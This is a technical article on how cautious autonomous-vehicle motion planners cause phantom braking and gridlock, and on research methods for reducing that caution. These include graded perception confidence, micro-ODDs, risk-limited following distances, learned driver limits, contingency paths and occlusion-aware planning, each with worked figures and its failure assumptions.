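In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Tesla cars, after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. Drivers reported that their cars had braked suddenly at highway speed for no visible reason while driver assistance was on. A driver close behind has to react as if the emergency were real.

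Stopping can also obstruct traffic. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stood still at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. The cars got past more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that some answers were delayed.

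Neither NHTSA nor Waymo attributed these events to a set-based planner, but such a planner could fail in both ways, by braking for an object that isn't there or by finding no action that is safe in every credible state.

The power cut also shows how a fallback can become overloaded. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask an operator for help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. On average, about eight operators are busy. If a power cut makes every car ask once every two minutes, that number rises to 250. A company that plans only for unrelated requests will have too few operators when one cause affects the whole fleet.

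False alarms also tempt engineers to weaken the safety system, as Uber did with its one-second delay before braking.

### Different confidence for different questions

One way to reduce caution is to demand very high confidence only where an error would be worst. Czarnecki's perception requirements, for example, allow a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ for detecting whether anything is in the lane but 10⁻⁴ for identifying whether it is a moving vehicle.

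In the running example, the planner keeps 110 m behind a car detected as moving and 159 m otherwise. If the system detects that the car is moving in 90% of cases, the minimum that Czarnecki requires, the average gap is about 115 m. If the planner required 10⁻⁹ for both questions and perception never reached that level on whether the car is moving, the gap would always be 159 m. These gaps follow from the requirements, and nobody has measured them on a road.

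The designer gives up equal protection against all errors. If the ego vehicle mistakes a stationary object for a moving car and the error lasts, it can hit the object at about 20 m/s. The looser figure is defensible only if stationary objects in the lane are rare. If one encounter in 1,000 involves such an object, and the miss rate of 10⁻⁴ holds for those encounters in particular, the vehicle misses a stationary object once in ten million encounters. The strict requirement is as hard to prove as before.

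### Narrow operating conditions

A planner can also stop preparing for ice on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues propose micro-ODDs, which are small regions of driving conditions, for this purpose. In their examples, with two cars travelling at 25 m/s, the following distance ranges from 1.4 m, when the ego vehicle has excellent brakes and the car ahead has very poor ones, to 727 m, when the ego vehicle is on ice and the car ahead has excellent grip. A single rule for all conditions would have to require 727 m everywhere.

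Even a coarse division of road surfaces greatly reduces the average gap. If a vehicle meets ice in 1% of its driving and always recognises it, the earlier gaps of 40.5 m on a good surface and 695 m on ice average out to 47 m.

Dividing a region further is worthwhile only if it shortens the gap in some common situation and the vehicle can tell the resulting regions apart. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a vehicle might brake occasionally to check its grip. They also suggest that it switch regions early, for example by acting as if there were ice when it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather, before it has detected any. A manufacturer could start with a few very cautious regions, for instance with a speed limit of 20 km/h, and add more permissive ones as engineers validate them.

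The choice of region can also depend on what is likely. Koopman and colleagues write that there would be "gridlock 24 hours a day" if a vehicle treated every parked car as hiding a child about to run out. They propose that the vehicle's prior belief in such a child be low in the middle of the night, higher when children are about, and very high when a ball rolls into the street. The vehicle would then protect a child who does run out at night less fully than it would by day.

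Choosing the wrong region can lead to a high-speed collision. A vehicle on ice that keeps a 40.5 m gap because it has classified the road as dry loses almost no speed before it reaches the lead car. If the lead car has good grip and stops, the collision speed is about 25 m/s. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work and report no driving tests of the scheme.

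### Limiting the risk instead of the set

Bernhard and colleagues add a risk threshold to RSS that limits the chance of keeping too short a distance. Their software finds the distance by repeated worst-case analysis. They compared the method with several other safety architectures in simulated motorway merging and found that designers can trade safety against performance by choosing the risk level.

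The amount of perception uncertainty matters as much as the threshold. The table lists following distances for the running example, assuming that only the lead car's speed is uncertain and that errors in the speed estimate follow a bell curve.

| Permitted risk | Standard deviation 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 105.8 m | 108.8 m | 114.4 m |
| 10⁻⁴ | 109.5 m | 115.8 m | 127.2 m |
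| 10⁻⁹ | 113.4 m | 123.0 m | 138.7 m |

With a standard deviation of 2 m/s and an accepted risk of 10⁻⁴, the vehicle keeps a distance of 127.2 m. Halving the standard deviation shortens this by 11.4 m, nearly as much as accepting 500 times the risk would. These figures depend on the distribution being accurate far out in its tail, where engineers have the least data.

In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of using such a distribution. They point out that the PURSS proposal for imprecise world models didn't examine the effect on performance. In their own simulation, a vehicle follows another at 60 to 80 km/h and estimates the lead car's grip. Underestimating it is dangerous because more grip lets the lead car brake harder.

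| Use of the grip estimate | Average gap, 0.1 s response | Average gap, 0.8 s response |
|---|---|---|
| none, always assume the most grip possible | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| add one fixed allowance for error | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| use the estimate if it is certain enough, otherwise assume the most grip | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| choose a safe value from the full distribution | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| the same, with a looser limit when a driver is supervising | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

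The best method shortens the gap by 4.31 m in both columns, which is 29% of the shorter gap and 13% of the longer one. Choosing a value from the distribution, which amounts to using the dangerous end of a credible interval, did clearly better than accepting or rejecting a single estimate. This is some of the most direct evidence that reporting a range can make a vehicle less cautious than assuming a fixed worst case.

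Adjusting the permitted risk to the situation added only 0.27 m. The limits were 10⁻⁵ with a supervising driver and 10⁻⁶ without one, which are only half a standard deviation apart on a bell curve. Groß and colleagues also cite a warning in ISO 26262 against dividing situations so finely that the safety requirements drop inappropriately.

The gain depends on a good estimate. With an estimated friction coefficient of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a limit of 10⁻⁵ requires a margin of more than 0.4. The estimate plus this margin exceeds the assumed physical maximum of 1.1, so the vehicle must assume the worst case again. The weather and the simulation errors are also assumed (the weather adds up to 465 days a year, so only the proportions are meaningful), and the comparison leaves out the follower's own grip.

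### Learning how other drivers behave

Over several seconds, most of the growth in a predicted set comes from what other drivers might do. Zhou, Gao and colleagues observe in *Robust Predictive Motion Planning by Learning Obstacle Uncertainty* (2024) that a car may be physically able to accelerate or brake at 8 m/s² while its driver stays within 2 m/s². After three seconds, the car could be up to 36 m ahead of or behind its expected position under the first limit, but only 9 m under the second.

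Their software learns the narrower limit while driving. It calculates the other car's accelerations from successive measurements of its speed, then shrinks and shifts the set of physically possible accelerations to get the smallest set that still contains every observed one. This requires no training data or assumptions about how often each acceleration occurs. They tested the method in simulation and on a small car-like robot.

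However, a driver's past accelerations don't bound future ones. If the software has seen 50 accelerations and the next 50 come from the same source in random order, all the new ones will fall within the observed range only a quarter of the time. Real accelerations change smoothly, so the odds are better in steady traffic, but a record of steady driving doesn't show how hard the driver will brake in an emergency.

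Sensor noise also makes it harder for the software to learn the acceleration limit. If each speed reading has a standard error of 0.1 m/s and readings are 0.08 s apart, the calculated acceleration has a standard error of 1.8 m/s², almost as large as the limit itself. Filtering reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

Yang and colleagues use a similar method, which starts with a narrow limit of 0.2 m/s² on acceleration along the road and widens it whenever a driver exceeds it. In their simulations, multiplying the noise covariance by ten lowered the ego vehicle's average speed from 19.3 to 15.9 m/s. A planner with fixed, wide limits averaged 15.75 m/s at the normal noise level, so poor sensing eliminated nearly all of the method's speed advantage.

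### Plans that share a beginning

A single plan that must be safe whatever other drivers do has to slow down for all of them. Yang and colleagues instead compute two paths together. The nominal path avoids the places where other cars will be if they hold their speed, while the contingency path avoids every place they could reach within their learned limits. The two paths must be identical for the first five steps, or 0.4 seconds, and may differ after that. The vehicle drives the first step and then plans again.

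The planner doesn't have to slow down now for something that may not happen, but its first step must leave at least one safe path open. Pek and colleagues' method looks for a fallback after the ordinary planner has proposed its path. With this planner, the fallback influences the path from the start, so switching to it should be less abrupt.

The main test replayed recorded US motorway traffic in which a car cuts in front of the ego vehicle. Each planner drove the scene three times at each of 11 starting distances.

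| What the planner avoids | Separate contingency path | Collisions | Average speed | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| predicted paths only | no | 27% | 19.86 m/s | 0.31 m |
| all accelerations up to 3 m/s² | yes | 0% | 15.75 m/s | 6.53 m |
| learned limits | no | 0% | 14.28 m/s | 5.61 m |
| learned limits | yes | 0% | 19.31 m/s | 1.48 m |

With learned limits and a contingency path, the vehicle was 23% faster than with the wide limits and almost as fast as the planner that crashed in nine of 33 runs. (The paper's conclusion gives a gain of 14% to 20%, which doesn't match its figures.) Neither the learned limits nor the contingency path was enough alone. The planner with wide limits was slow even though it had a contingency path. The planner with learned limits but no contingency path was the slowest of all, though it used different software, which may account for part of the difference.

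No collisions in 33 runs of a single scene is weak evidence of safety, since a true collision rate of 8% would produce that result in about one of every 16 such sets of runs. The 3 m/s² limit is also well short of emergency braking. The proof of continued safety requires other drivers to stay within the learned limits over the whole four-second plan, so it doesn't cover the four seconds before a driver first exceeds them, when it is most needed.

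How cautiously the vehicle drives depends on the length of the plans' shared beginning. At a simulated junction, it drove assertively with up to 10 shared steps, but with 20 or more it slowed until the other drivers' intentions were clear.

### Postponing a decision about a doubtful object

In *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, Taş and Stiller (2020) use plans with a shared beginning to handle objects that may not exist. False detections typically disappear within half a second as new sensor data arrive, so a planner that can wait that long often avoids braking for them.

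The software plans one path that ignores the object and one that treats it as real, with a common first part. It then minimises a weighted sum of their costs:

$$J = w_A J_A + w_B J_B$$

*A* is the path that ignores the object and *B* is the path that reacts to it. The weights come from the object's existence probability and the detector's known error rates. Suppose a real object would require braking at 3 m/s², the weight on *B* is 20%, and discomfort grows with the square of the difference between the actual braking and each path's ideal braking. The vehicle then first brakes at 0.6 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice.

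The existence probability affects only comfort. A separate constraint requires that, throughout the common part, full braking would still stop the vehicle before the object's nearest possible position. At 15 m/s, a vehicle that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 14.1 m to stop, and it travels another 7.5 m if it waits half a second before braking. It can therefore postpone the decision that long for an object 22 m ahead, but not for the possible pedestrian at 16 m in the earlier example.

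Taş and Stiller report no experiments, so the gain is unknown. Their constraint also relies on full braking as a safe fallback, but braking that hard isn't safe if another car is close behind.

### Moving to see more

If a planner has to avoid everything a hidden road user might do, it often can't enter a junction at all. In *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, Zhang and Fisac (2021) reduce this caution by taking into account that the vehicle will see more as it moves and can react to what it sees.

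They treat the problem as a game between the ego vehicle and a hidden driver who tries to hit it. Two sets decide the outcome at each time *t*. The hidden set *H*(*t*) contains every state the other driver could have reached without coming into view. The danger zone *D*(*t*) contains every state from which the ego vehicle could no longer avoid a collision, even if it saw the other car. A planned path is safe if the two never overlap:

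$$H(t) \cap D(t) = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } t$$

Suppose the ego vehicle is three seconds from a junction that takes two seconds to cross, and cars on the other road travel at up to 15 m/s. To commit to crossing now, it would have to see 75 m of empty road, because a hidden car could cover that distance in the five seconds it needs to reach and clear the junction. As long as it can still stop before the junction, no hidden car can force a collision there, so the danger zone is empty. It can therefore drive on and decide at the last point where it can still stop. If that point is half a second before the junction, 37.5 m of empty road is enough, and by then it can see further past any parked trucks.

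In the driving simulator CARLA, a planner that avoided the entire reachable set of hidden cars always stopped at such a junction and stayed there. With the new method, the vehicle slowed, checked for traffic, and either drove through or gave way, depending on when the other car appeared. To overtake a truck, it first dropped back to widen its view, then moved out while keeping the option of returning to its lane. It completed the manoeuvre in one test and abandoned it in the other because an oncoming car appeared earlier. The comparison planner stayed behind the truck.

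These are individual runs rather than averages, and the simulator supplied the exact state of every visible car. The method depends on detecting another car as soon as it comes into view. If the detector misses an oncoming car for half a second while the gap between them closes at 40 m/s, the ego vehicle has 20 m less distance than the plan assumed. Zhang and Fisac's method also treats only one hidden road user at a time in this way, and the vehicle must still avoid the full reachable sets of any others.

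### What each remedy relies on

| Remedy | What it assumes | What happens if that is false |
|---|---|---|
| Graded confidence | the errors with looser limits are rare or do little harm | the vehicle follows a stationary object as if it were a moving car |
| Narrow operating conditions | the vehicle recognises which conditions it is in | its gap may be far too short, as on unnoticed ice |
| Risk-limited envelopes | the error distribution is right, including its tail | the real risk exceeds the chosen limit without any warning |
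| Learned behaviour limits | drivers will keep within what they have done so far | another car leaves its predicted region, and the limits widen only afterwards |
| Contingency plans | the contingency path covers whatever others do | the vehicle has kept its speed and has less room to recover |
| Postponed decisions | full braking remains possible and safe | the vehicle hits the object, or the car behind hits the vehicle |
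| Moving to see more | the sensors detect road users as soon as they come into view | the vehicle is already in the junction or the oncoming lane when it detects the other car |
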